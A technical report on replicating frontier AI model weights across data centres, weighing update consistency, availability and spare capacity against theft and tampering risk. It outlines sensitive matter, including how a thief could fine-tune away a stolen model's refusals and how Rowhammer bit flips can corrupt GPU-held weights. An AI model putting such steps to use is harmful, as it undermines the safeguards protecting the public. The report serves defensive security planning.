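# Replicating frontier model weights across data centres and keeping every copy up to date

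## What is copied, and what counts as an update

A large language model like the one behind ChatGPT or Claude runs in many data centres at once. Each data centre needs its own full copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Keeping the copies consistent is a problem of data replication, which database researchers have studied since the 1970s. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, add two new difficulties. Their weights are expensive to produce and worth stealing, so every extra copy must be guarded. Some updates are also meant to stop a model from helping with something dangerous, and in a data centre that misses one, the model keeps giving answers the developer wanted to stop.

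In this report, a *site* is a data centre or cloud region that holds the weights and answers requests. A *copy*, or replica, is a complete set of the weights.

### Weights and their size

*Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting AI data centres, describes weights as massive matrices. The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, and the size of a copy is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. The number format determines the bytes per parameter. BF16 uses 16 bits, or two bytes, FP8 uses one byte, and the 4-bit formats use half a byte plus a little overhead.

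Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1.03 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, is available in more than one format. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running the model, lists a lossless 595 GB build that uses four bits for most parameters and 16 for the rest. *Kimi K2.6 RAM GGUF* gives the size of an eight-bit version as 1.1 TB. The larger file contains no extra information, because Moonshot released most of the model at four bits and the conversion only stores the same values using more bits. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but takes up only 865 GB, according to *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026), or little more than half a byte per parameter. Xiaomi lists its MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1.02 trillion parameters in FP8, or about 1 TB.

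All these models use a mixture-of-experts design, which passes each fragment of text through only a few of the model's many sub-networks (the experts). MiMo-V2.5-Pro uses 42 billion parameters for each fragment, about 4% of the total. A site still needs all the parameters, because the next fragment may use different experts.

### From the training cluster to accelerator memory

Much of the published engineering work on moving weights comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which one group of machines adjusts the model and another group, the rollout engines, runs the latest weights to produce practice answers. The first group has to send new weights to the second every few steps. Public releases are far less frequent and come after testing, but the weights are moved in much the same way.

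The weights start out split across the accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) of the training cluster. For a release, the developer gathers the pieces into a set of files and puts them in a master store. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes a simple store in which the trainer uploads weights to a shared bucket and servers in other regions or clouds download them, with no direct connection between the trainer and the servers.

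The weights are next copied to storage at the site. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so outsiders can see how this step works for its models. In NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a recipe for serving a later release of V4 Pro, the operator first downloads 832 GiB of files to a disk volume that every machine in the cluster can read. A server then reads the files into host memory, the ordinary memory beside its processor, and from there into the memory of its accelerators, eight H200 chips in the smallest of NVIDIA's set-ups. The model can't answer requests until the files are loaded, and NVIDIA allows 15 to 20 minutes for that first load on H200s.

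The files on disk are a *stored copy*, and the weights in accelerator memory are a *working copy*. Weights pass through host memory on the way from disk to accelerator, and often stay there after loading. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect on start-up time for a small model of 16 GB. With the weights still in host memory, the serving software started in about 11 seconds, whether the files were on a network drive or a local one. When host memory was emptied first, starting took roughly 18 times as long. But *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) attributes only 5–11% of a cold start to loading weights. Storage speed probably explains much of the difference, as the disks in the first test delivered at most 130 MB a second. To produce a working copy, the software has to load the weights and also do set-up work, such as compiling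 code for the chips.

A working copy need not match its stored copy byte for byte. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, by Hao, Hegde and colleagues, describes how vLLM, a widely used serving program, changes weights as they arrive. It fuses some matrices, rearranges them, cuts out the slice that each chip needs and may convert the numbers to a smaller format. In *fabric-lib* (2025), the weights of trillion-parameter models leave 256 training GPUs in BF16 and reach 128 serving GPUs in FP8. Stored copies can also differ. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the recipe for the earlier release, has two sets of files of about 865 GB each, one for B200 chips and one for all other chips, so a site with both kinds of hardware would store the model twice. Anyone checking that a site runs the right weights therefore has to know which form to expect.

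The number of working copies depends on traffic. Hao and colleagues tested Kimi K2, a predecessor of K2.6 that takes up about 2 TB in BF16, on 16 serving machines. Each copy was spread across four machines, so there were four working copies, and each update moved 7.9 TB. Stored copies also multiply when each server keeps the files on its own disk instead of reading them from a shared volume. Thiergart says that in 2025 some developers still had weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, a habit she expected them to scale back. An operator who counts only serving machines will miss these copies.

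### Reads and writes

In a database, a read fetches an item from one or more copies, and a write changes the item. For a model, a read is a request that one working copy answers. A write is the release of a new *version*, a numbered set of weights that does not change after release.

The comparison with databases is close, but a database read returns the stored item, while a prompt returns text computed from the model's weights. Serving systems usually choose words partly at random, so two sites with the same version can answer the same prompt differently. Comparing answers is therefore a poor way to find a *stale copy*, one that still runs an older version.

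Each request changes the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. The cache is part of a conversation rather than the model, so it does not need to match across sites. It matters only when the model version changes. The system described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) empties the cache whenever new weights arrive, so that no conversation mixes results from two versions.

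Some database schemes consult several copies on every read to be sure of seeing the latest write. *Cheap Recovery*, a paper on storage clusters, compares these with schemes that read only one copy. To survive *N* failures, a scheme that reads one copy needs *N* + 1 copies, while a scheme based on quorums, sets of copies large enough that any two overlap, needs 2*N* + 1 and sends each read to a majority. For a language model with five sites, that would mean running every prompt three times. The paper's shortcut, which fetches the full value from one machine and only the timestamp from the others, carries over much better. Before answering a prompt, a site could compare its version number, which is only a few bytes long, with those of other sites.

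Weights are easy to replicate in most respects. They have only one publisher, so two writers never make conflicting changes to the same item, a problem that much of database theory addresses. In Hugging Face's design, the trainer writes and the servers read, and the trainer doesn't need to know how many servers there are. Versions also never change. *TensorCast* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a system for managing model data across a cluster, treats weights in serving as immutable and separates their identity from where they are stored and how a machine loads them. A correct copy of version 7 therefore stays correct, and the only question is whether version 7 is still current.

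A model is also replaced as a whole. A bank can change one balance in a table without touching the rest, but a model with half its layers from one version and half from another is a third model that nobody has tested. *InstantInfer* (2026), a study of start-up times, notes that a developer who updates the weights has to reload the entire model. NVIDIA likewise warns that the two releases of DeepSeek V4 Pro must not share a cache on disk. A developer can send only the numbers that changed, in a file called a *delta*, but in Hugging Face's system the receiver still rebuilds every changed matrix in full before passing it to the serving program.

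Model weights are read far more often than they are written. A service that answers 1,000 requests a second and releases a version every 30 days handles about 2.6 billion reads for each write. For such data, database theory's standard recommendation is to read one copy and write all of them. *An Efficient Read Dominant Data Replication Protocol under Serial Isolation* (2014) describes this rule as optimal for the capacity and availability of reads, and as the worst for the availability of writes. Accepting that trade-off because writes are rare assumes that the harm from delayed writes is roughly proportional to how often writes occur. A fix for a model that has begun to give out dangerous instructions may be the only write of the month, but delaying it by a day could matter more than delaying every other release that year by a day.

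### What a safety update sends

The largest kind of safety update is a full *safety fine-tune*, further training meant to change how the model behaves on harmful or risky requests. It can alter any parameter, so each site must receive either the full set of weights again, about 1 TB for a trillion parameters at one byte each, or a delta containing only the changes. Hugging Face reports that about 99% of BF16 weights stay identical from one step of reinforcement learning to the next, and cites a measurement by the company Fireworks in which the average delta was 20.3 GiB and the full model was 1,024 GiB. Those figures describe neighbouring steps at a very low learning rate. A safety fine-tune may be hundreds of steps away from the version it replaces, so its delta could be much larger.

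A developer can instead train a small adapter and leave the original weights unchanged. The usual type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to a weight matrix *W*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. A square matrix 7,168 numbers wide, the internal width of Kimi K2.6, holds about 51.4 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it has one matrix of 7,168 × 16 and one of 16 × 7,168, which together hold 229,376 numbers, less than half a percent as many. Even with an adapter on every matrix of a trillion-parameter model, the developer would need to send only gigabytes or tens of gigabytes to each site. Several adapters can share one set of accelerators, as *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes in its survey of serving systems. However, each version now has two parts, and the record of the current version has to name both, because a site with the base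 weights but no adapter still runs normally and behaves as it did before the update.

Adding or updating a separate classifier leaves the main model unchanged. The classifier is usually a much smaller model that reads the user's request, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The developer sends only the classifier's weights and the score at which it should block. A classifier with eight billion parameters in BF16 would take about 16 GB, while a change to the score alone takes a few bytes. Classifiers can also run separately from the main model, for instance at a gateway that handles all requests, in which case the number of copies to update does not depend on the number of sites that host the main model.

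The smallest kind of update is a change to the system prompt, the text that the developer places before every conversation. It is only some kilobytes long, and a site can apply it to the next conversation without reloading anything. It is also the easiest update to lose, because requests that reach the model without the prompt get the old behaviour.

A thief who takes the main weights does not get the classifier or the prompt, and can run the model without a separate adapter. Thiergart points out that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove safety fine-tuning.

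### Two rules and five sites

Database theory has two rules for keeping copies up to date, and both let any one copy answer a request. Under *read-one-write-all* (ROWA), an update takes effect only when every copy has it. Under *write-all-available* (WAA, also known as ROWAA or available copies), an update goes to every copy that the publisher can reach.

Both have current counterparts in reinforcement learning. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), a post-training system, the trainer transfers new weights to every rollout engine, and the engines then start generating with them. The system that Hao and colleagues describe sends each update only to the engines running at the time. An engine that has failed and recovered waits for the next update and loads it before resuming work. In both systems, a single trainer oversees nearby machines, and an engine that falls behind spoils some training data at worst.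 Updates are harder to manage across sites that are on different continents and serve the public.

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A developer has five sites, each up 99% of the time and so down for about three and a half days a year. The service receives 1,000 requests a second, split equally among the sites, so each handles 200. The model has one trillion parameters at one byte each, so a copy takes up about 1 TB. A site may run many working copies, but they load from the same store and change version together, so the site counts as one copy under either rule.

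The example also assumes that sites fail independently. Real sites share software, suppliers and sometimes a mistaken configuration, so they fail together more often than that assumption implies. With one stored copy at each of the five sites and another in the master store, the developer has six complete sets of the weights on disk, about 6 TB in total, and at least five more in accelerator memory when every site is running.

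## What each further copy adds to the risk of theft and tampering

Replication makes the service more reliable but also makes the weights harder to keep secret. With copies at five sites, the service can still answer requests if four fail, but a thief who steals the weights from any one site has the whole model.

Cryptographers faced the same conflict when deciding where to keep encryption keys. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir notes that keeping a key in one well-guarded place is the most secure choice, but a single accident there can make it inaccessible, while keeping copies in several places makes a security breach more likely. *How to Securely Replicate Services* (1994) applies the argument to servers, since protecting many of them from intruders is harder, or at least takes more resources. Engineers often run different software on each replica so that one bug can't bring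 them all down. But Yin, Venkataramani and colleagues point out in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Confidentiality* that this also raises the odds that at least one replica has the single exploitable bug an attacker needs.

### The chance of losing at least one copy

Suppose that thieves succeed at any given site with probability *q* in a year, and that success at one site has no bearing on success at another. Each site keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* sites do so with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

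1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For a real site, *q* is a guess. If it is set at 1% for illustration, the yearly risk is 1% with one site, 4.9% with five and 18.2% with twenty. Each further site adds nearly as much risk as the first, with the fifth adding 0.96 percentage points and the twentieth 0.83. The availability gained from each further site shrinks much faster. If each site is down 1% of the time, a second copy cuts the chance of a total outage from 1% to 0.01%, and a third to 0.0001%. A developer may still want more sites for their capacity.

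The five sites are down for some days every year and then recover, but a theft is permanent, so the risk of theft accumulates and reaches 14% over three years. The number *n* should include every place from which someone could take a complete copy, not only the places that serve customers. In the example, counting the master store raises *n* to six and the yearly risk to 5.9%.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that breaches at different sites are independent. Let *c* be the yearly chance of an event that opens every site at once, such as the theft of a master credential or the discovery of a flaw in software that all the sites run. The total risk becomes 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *c* and each site's own risk *q* are both 1%, the total for five sites is 5.9%. Closing four of them would reduce it to 2%, but closing sites cannot reduce it below *c*.

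One badly protected site changes the result much more. If one site has a 10% risk and the other four stay at 1%, the total risk is 13.5%. Halving the risk at the other four would only lower the total to 11.8%, while closing the bad site would lower it to 3.9%.

| Sites | 1% risk at each | The same, plus a 1% shared cause | One site at 10%, the rest at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
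| 5 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 19.0% | 25.6% |

In the third column, the shared cause is an extra risk. Suppose instead that each site's total stays at 1%, but half of it comes from causes that all the sites share. The risk for five sites then falls from 4.9% to about 3%, because thefts now tend to happen together, and a second theft of the same weights does the developer little further harm. With outages it is the other way round, since shared faults are the ones that take the whole service down. So a developer who makes all the sites alike may lower the risk of theft while raising the risk of a total outage. I wouldn't lean on this too hard

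Replicating weights creates shared causes of theft and tampering across the copies. One is the system that sends keys and weights to many sites, which a company with one site would not need.

An attacker who can make only one attempt will look for the weakest site, and each new site could be the weakest.

### RAND's study and the standards that followed

Most later work on the subject takes its terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. These range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover, and most have precedents in real attacks on other systems. The study sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a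 security level for each, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and logs; encryption as far as practicable |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central management of storage; interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of security |
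| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; eight independent layers |

At SL2, RAND advises developers to centralise all copies on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring, because many other protections depend on it. A developer can still keep copies at five sites, but someone has to know where every copy is. RAND warns that thieves can steal the weights from an otherwise well-defended company if a less secure copy exists. In its examples, which come from outside AI, thieves stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop containing records on 17.5 million people, and attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment. A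 less secure copy of the weights might be a checkpoint left over from training or a researcher's temporary file.

SL5 requires an isolated network except for production use, and this exception covers serving sites. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and called for new hardware that would let a production model run at that level.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether to cut access to the weights to the low tens of people, which some wanted and others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Replication makes that number harder to reach. Staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, so one such post at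 each of five sites takes at least 25. A developer with many sites would have to arrange the work so that local staff can run the machines without being able to read the weights.

Later work has mostly confirmed how far the industry is from the upper levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, one of the RAND study's researchers, writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. He proposes a US government programme that would begin with small prototype sites for running models rather than training them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of AI training sites and concludes that the standards were written for a different kind of data centre. It covers only sites that one company owns and uses for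 training. The standards would be harder to apply to sites that serve models, especially rented ones.

In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) and took comments until 25 September. The draft describes threats to the computing environment and suggests defences, but leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, staff and the supply chain as a whole to separate work. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres still lack established standards. A developer therefore has no agreed test of whether a sixth site is as secure as the first five.

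### What a new site brings with it

First, each further copy adds people, and RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant danger. The study explains that insiders are easier to recruit than outsiders tend to assume, because a foreign intelligence service can pose as a business partner or as a campaigner whose views the employee already shares. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, since they can act on their own inside the data centre. Unlike a technician who works at one site, an agent that manages all five is a shared cause in the sense of the formula.

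Each building also needs its own guards, locks and searches for hidden devices. An attacker near the hardware may not need to touch it, because chips give off electrical and electromagnetic signals that can reveal what they are processing. Many experts think such a side channel is too slow to leak a terabyte of weights, but a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long, and a thief who has the key can read an encrypted copy taken from elsewhere. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the policy institute IAPS, says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks and that secret designs make this hard for independent researchers to check.

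A new site adds less risk from suppliers the more closely it resembles the existing ones. If it uses the same chips and software, most of that risk was already there, because the same compromised component could affect every site. In December 2022, for example, attackers slipped a malicious package into preview builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and took data from the systems that installed it. A second site running the same build would have had the same problem. A site with another maker's chips adds new firmware, drivers and repair contractors. A rented site may also be shared with other customers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a provider does not properly clear accelerator memory after one customer's job, the next customer may be able to read what remains.

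Every site that serves the model must be able to decrypt its copy. If all the sites share one key, a thief who steals it from one site can decrypt the files at every other. Separate keys prevent this, but they don't change the theft formula, because each site's files contain the whole model.

Guo and Tomlinson note that connecting data centres to train a model together exposes their internal networks to attackers, who may intercept traffic or pose as one end of the connection. A serving site that receives new versions from outside has a similar exposure, though it needs the link less often. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the management network, which administrators use to restart and repair machines remotely, as a place where one compromise can spread across a whole cluster. If a single management network spans five sites, a breach could spread across all five.

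The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. IAPS points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte and that moving one unnoticed is difficult. A site that only answers questions also needs to send out little data. If an average answer takes up 2,000 bytes, a site handling 200 requests a second sends 400,000 bytes a second. If hardware capped its output at that rate, a thief would need 29 days to get 1 TB out, even with every real answer blocked. An unrestricted link of 10 gigabits a second could carry the same file in about 13 minutes. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm legitimate use. The limit is easiest to keep at a site that receives weights and never forwards them. A site that passes new versions on to its neighbours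 needs a fast outgoing link, which a thief might find a way to use.

Finally, each copy is subject to the law of the country where it is stored. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but it notes that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. A government can send officers to the site or pressure the company that runs the building. IAPS expects energy shortages and permit delays to push many AI data centres outside the West, and considers sites there especially vulnerable. Each new country adds another government to consider, and the weak site in the formula may well be the one where guards can't refuse officers entry.

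### Why a safety fine-tune does not protect stolen weights

The refusals that a safety fine-tune adds are stored in the weights, so a thief can train them away, as Thiergart noted. The thief collects requests that the model refuses, pairs them with compliant answers and trains the model further on those pairs. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe fine-tuning as a quick way for users to customise openly published models. A thief with a closed model's weights is in the same position as those users, except that the thief must also work out the model's architecture. The small adapters that let a developer send a safety fix in a few gigabytes also let a thief train the opposite change without retraining the whole model.

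RAND lists only two things a thief needs to run a stolen model without restrictions. One is computing power, which it estimated in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The other is the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests might still stop someone who only runs the stolen files and types in questions. But anyone able to steal a terabyte from a guarded data centre could probably also manage the modest training run needed to remove those refusals. If the model never learned a dangerous skill, the thief would have to teach it that skill rather than remove a refusal.

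Later updates don't reach a stolen copy either. If the developer discovers that version 7 gives dangerous advice and replaces it with version 8 in every data centre, the thief still has version 7. The developer can't roll back a stolen copy, block its user's account or see what anyone asks it.

### Splitting the key among the sites

In *How to Make Replicated Data Secure*, Herlihy and Tygar (1987) address the same problem, that physical security is harder to guarantee when data sits in many places. They propose keeping the data encrypted at every site and dividing the decryption key among the sites, so that an intruder who reads fewer than a set number of sites learns nothing about the data. They say the method needs only slightly more message traffic than ordinary protection against failures.

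The division relies on Shamir's threshold scheme, in which any *k* of *n* pieces are enough to recover a secret, but *k* − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. In the simplest case, *k* is two. If the secret is 7, the pieces can be points on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, with the slope of 3 chosen at random. The first site gets (1, 10), the second (2, 13), the third (3, 16), and so on. Any two points determine the line, and the secret is the value where it crosses the vertical axis. Lines through a single point can cross that axis anywhere, so one site's point reveals nothing about the secret. A scheme that requires three pieces uses a parabola instead of a line. Real systems do the arithmetic in a finite number system so that a piece gives no hint of the secret's size.

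With a threshold of three in the five-site example, a thief has to break into at least three sites in a year. At 1% each, the chance of that is about 0.001%, or one in 100,000, compared with 4.9% when one site is enough. The developer also needs three working sites to put the key together. Each site is down 1% of the time, so the key is unavailable for about 0.001% of the time, or about five minutes a year. Both figures assume that break-ins and outages at different sites are independent. If there is a 1% chance each year that a single flaw opens every site, the risk of theft rises to about 1%, however the developer divides the key.

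These figures apply to stored copies. A working copy multiplies its weights by the numbers that represent a user's prompt, and ordinary accelerators can do that only with unencrypted weights. To start serving, a site collects enough pieces to rebuild the key, decrypts the files and loads the weights into memory. An intruder with enough control of that site can then take the weights from memory without any pieces from the other sites. Yin and colleagues say that, in general, secret sharing suits services that only store or pass on data they can't read. All five sites in the example serve continuously, so the 4.9% risk falls only to the extent that thieves would have targeted the disks.

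The method is still useful for backups, for a standby site that holds encrypted files without running the model, and for old disks that someone forgets to destroy. None of these has to count as a full copy in the theft formula as long as the key stays divided. However, a site that loses power can't reload its model until it reaches enough of the other sites. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory outside a protected part of the chip, is the main candidate for protecting working copies, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as a next step.

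Yin and colleagues propose filtering the replicas' output instead. In their design, replicas can reach the outside world only through a chain of filtering machines, each of which checks that enough replicas have signed the same reply. If at most *h* filters can be compromised, a chain of *h* + 1 contains at least one uncompromised filter, which will block a reply that only one hacked replica produced. The scheme is a poor fit for a language model because several sites would have to run every prompt, and their answers would often differ even when none of them had been hacked. A chain of independent filters could still enforce simpler rules, such as the limit on outgoing data.

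### Tampering with a copy

RAND's levels cover theft but not the integrity of the model. The risks of theft and tampering grow differently with the number of sites. A stolen copy is a complete loss wherever it came from, but if someone alters the weights at one of five sites, only a fifth of requests reach the altered model. Let *t* be the chance that a given site is running altered weights. Adding sites makes it more likely that at least one is affected, but each site handles a smaller share of the traffic, so the expected share of requests that reach an altered copy stays at *t*. An attacker who wants to affect everyone has to change the weights before they leave the master store, so that replication copies the change to every site.

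Extra copies also help repair damage from tampering. A site can compute a short fingerprint of its stored files, compare it with the one the developer published for that version, and fetch a clean copy from elsewhere if the two differ. This check alone does not stop a downgrade attack, in which an attacker substitutes genuine files from an older version. It is also harder to apply to a working copy, which can differ from the stored files even when no one has tampered with it.

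Attackers may be able to alter a working copy without changing the stored files. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA accelerators. Rowhammer attacks repeatedly read the same parts of a memory chip until electrical disturbance flips nearby bits. The attack lowered the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. A single flipped bit can have a large effect because some bits set a number's scale. In the BF16 format, eight of the 16 bits do this, and flipping the highest of those eight turns a weight of 0.5 into roughly 170 trillion trillion trillion.

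The result does not carry over directly to frontier models. The attack worked on cards with GDDR6 memory, but large data centres mostly use high-bandwidth memory, which is built differently. The attacker also has to run code on the same accelerator as the victim, so the danger is greatest where customers share hardware. A collapse in accuracy is easy to notice, and removing a model's refusals while leaving everything else intact would require far more control over which bits change.

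A model can also give wrong answers without having been attacked. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip miscalculates without reporting an error. They also mention mistakes, such as putting an unapproved model into production, and recommend that a person give final approval before a model goes live.

Reloading the weights from a clean stored copy repairs flipped bits, but it does not remove an attacker from the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a machine. Guo and Tomlinson rank this among the most serious threats to AI data centres, because malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. A site with compromised firmware can receive every new version on time, pass a check of its stored files and still run something else, so a developer who suspects tampering has to verify the machine before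 trusting it with another copy.

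## Choosing how many sites hold the weights

Each site after the first adds almost as much theft risk as the first did, so it is worth adding only if its benefits outweigh that risk. An extra site might keep the model running when other sites fail, reduce the spare capacity that the service needs, or let the developer serve customers whose data can't leave their country. Each of these benefits stops growing at a different number of sites.

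### Availability and theft risk

*Replicated Data Management in Distributed Systems* (Ahamad, Ammar and Cheung) defines data availability as the probability that enough of the system is working to satisfy an arriving request. Both update rules let any one copy answer a request, so the model is unavailable only when every site is down, though a rule may require every site to be up for an update. If each of n sites is down 1% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all are down at once is 0.01ⁿ, or 1 in 100 for one site (about 3.7 days a year), 1 in 10,000 for two (53 minutes) and 1 in a million for three (32 seconds).

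If a shared cause, such as a bad configuration, also takes down all the sites together 0.01% of the time, a service with two sites is down for 105 minutes a year. A third site reduces that to 53 minutes, nearly all of it from the shared outage, which extra sites can't reduce. The third site saves about 52 minutes a year with or without the shared cause, but with the shared cause it halves the downtime instead of cutting it to a hundredth. A fourth site saves only half a minute.

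| Sites | Downtime a year, independent failures | Downtime a year with the shared outage | Yearly theft risk | Spare capacity to survive losing one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 days | 3.7 days | 1.0% | Impossible |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 105 minutes | 2.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 3.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.3 seconds | 53 minutes | 3.9% | 33% |
| 5 | Almost none | 53 minutes | 4.9% | 25% |
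| 10 | Almost none | 53 minutes | 9.6% | 11% |

The theft column uses the earlier formula with a 1% risk at each site and leaves out the master store. The theft risk rises with every added site, while the downtime figure stops falling at three. For availability alone, the developer needs two or three sites. To reduce downtime further, the developer would need to address the shared cause rather than build a fourth site.

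### Outages that crossed regions

Recent outages suggest that 53 minutes a year of downtime from a shared cause is not a pessimistic assumption. On 12 June 2025, a Google Cloud service crashed in every region (group of data centres) at once. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google had released the faulty code region by region, which normally limits the damage from a bug, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. Google's databases then copied one such change, with some fields left blank by mistake, around the world within seconds. Three sites that relied on that service would have failed together.

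Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a 14.5-hour disruption in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces it to automation that erased the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Most of the damage stayed in the region, but for 93 minutes, customers of the Redshift data warehouse in all AWS regions could not use one common type of login to run queries, because Redshift looked up user groups in Northern Virginia. A model service that checks permissions or fetches keys in a single region has the same weakness.

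Wartime drone strikes in the Middle East tested whether separate data centres fail independently. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS said in early March that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near a facility in Bahrain had damaged infrastructure there. Each AWS region consists of several separate data centres, called availability zones, which are supposed to back each other up after a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports that nearby drones disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month.

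If two regions are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, they should be down together for 53 minutes a year. But AWS expected a prolonged recovery from the March strikes alone. Bahrain lost only one zone in the first attack, so a service spread across its other zones may have kept running. Even so, a developer should not count two sites in the Gulf as independent. Three sites on different continents, each able to run without the others' control systems, would probably give better availability than five in one part of the world.

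### Spare capacity

A service can be up and still fail to answer most requests. In the five-site example, if four sites fail, the fifth can answer 200 of the 1,000 requests that arrive each second. If the developer builds no spare capacity, a failed site's share of the traffic is lost. Each site is down 1% of the time, so the service loses 1% of requests on average, whether it has two sites or twenty. Adding sites makes outages smaller but more frequent.

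To keep serving everyone after losing one of *n* sites, the other *n* − 1 must be able to carry all the traffic. This takes spare capacity equal to 1/(*n* − 1) of that traffic. If traffic is 1,000 requests a second, two sites must each be able to handle 1,000, for a total capacity of 2,000. With five sites, each must handle 250, for a total of 1,250. Needing less spare capacity is therefore a much better reason than availability to go beyond three sites.

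Spare capacity for the loss of one site gives incomplete protection. If failures are independent, exactly one of the five sites is down for about 17.5 days a year, and the spare capacity covers those days. Two or more are down for about 8.6 hours a year, and for most of that time the three remaining sites can serve 75% of requests. Serving every request with two sites down requires spare capacity of 2/(*n* − 2) for *n* sites, or 67% for five.

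An operator can use spare capacity for batch work, which it can postpone when a site fails. AWS, for example, sells batch processing for Claude Opus 5. Modular's guide to serving models, *Multi-cloud and cross-region inference*, recommends several regions partly as headroom for sudden surges in demand. But an operator that has used its headroom on a surge has none left if a site then fails.

Each extra site saves less capacity than the one before. The third saves 500 requests a second, the fourth 167, the fifth 83 and the sixth 50, but each adds about one percentage point to the yearly risk of theft. In money terms, a fifth site saves 8.3% of the yearly bill for normal capacity and raises the expected yearly loss by 0.96% of what a theft would cost. It is therefore worth adding only if that bill exceeds about 12% of the cost of a theft. The threshold is 2% for a third site, 6% for a fourth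 and 19% for a sixth. If a theft would cost $10 billion, a fifth site is worth adding only if the developer spends more than about $1.2 billion a year on normal capacity for this model.

Doubling the assumed 1% theft risk would roughly double these thresholds. The thresholds also exclude the cost of building and guarding a new site, which further weakens the case for adding one.

### Law, supply and distance

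Many developers will end up with more sites than this calculation supports, because other constraints determine where a model can run. Data-residency rules, which require companies to process certain data within a country or region, are probably the hardest to avoid. Modular gives the example of requests from European users that may go only to European regions, even when accelerators in the US are idle.

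Such rules also divide the spare capacity. Suppose the example service has six sites and can send any request to any of them. To survive the loss of one site, it needs 20% spare capacity, which brings the total to 1,200 requests a second. If the law splits those sites into three pairs, in the US, Europe and Australia, each site must be able to carry its whole area's traffic, and the total rises to 2,000. The theft risk is 5.9% either way.

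Some customers need a region to themselves. In November, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) that approved customers could use Claude Mythos 5.2, its most advanced cybersecurity model, in AWS GovCloud. GovCloud, which US citizens operate, was the first region where they could use Mythos for work subject to ITAR, the US rules on arms exports.

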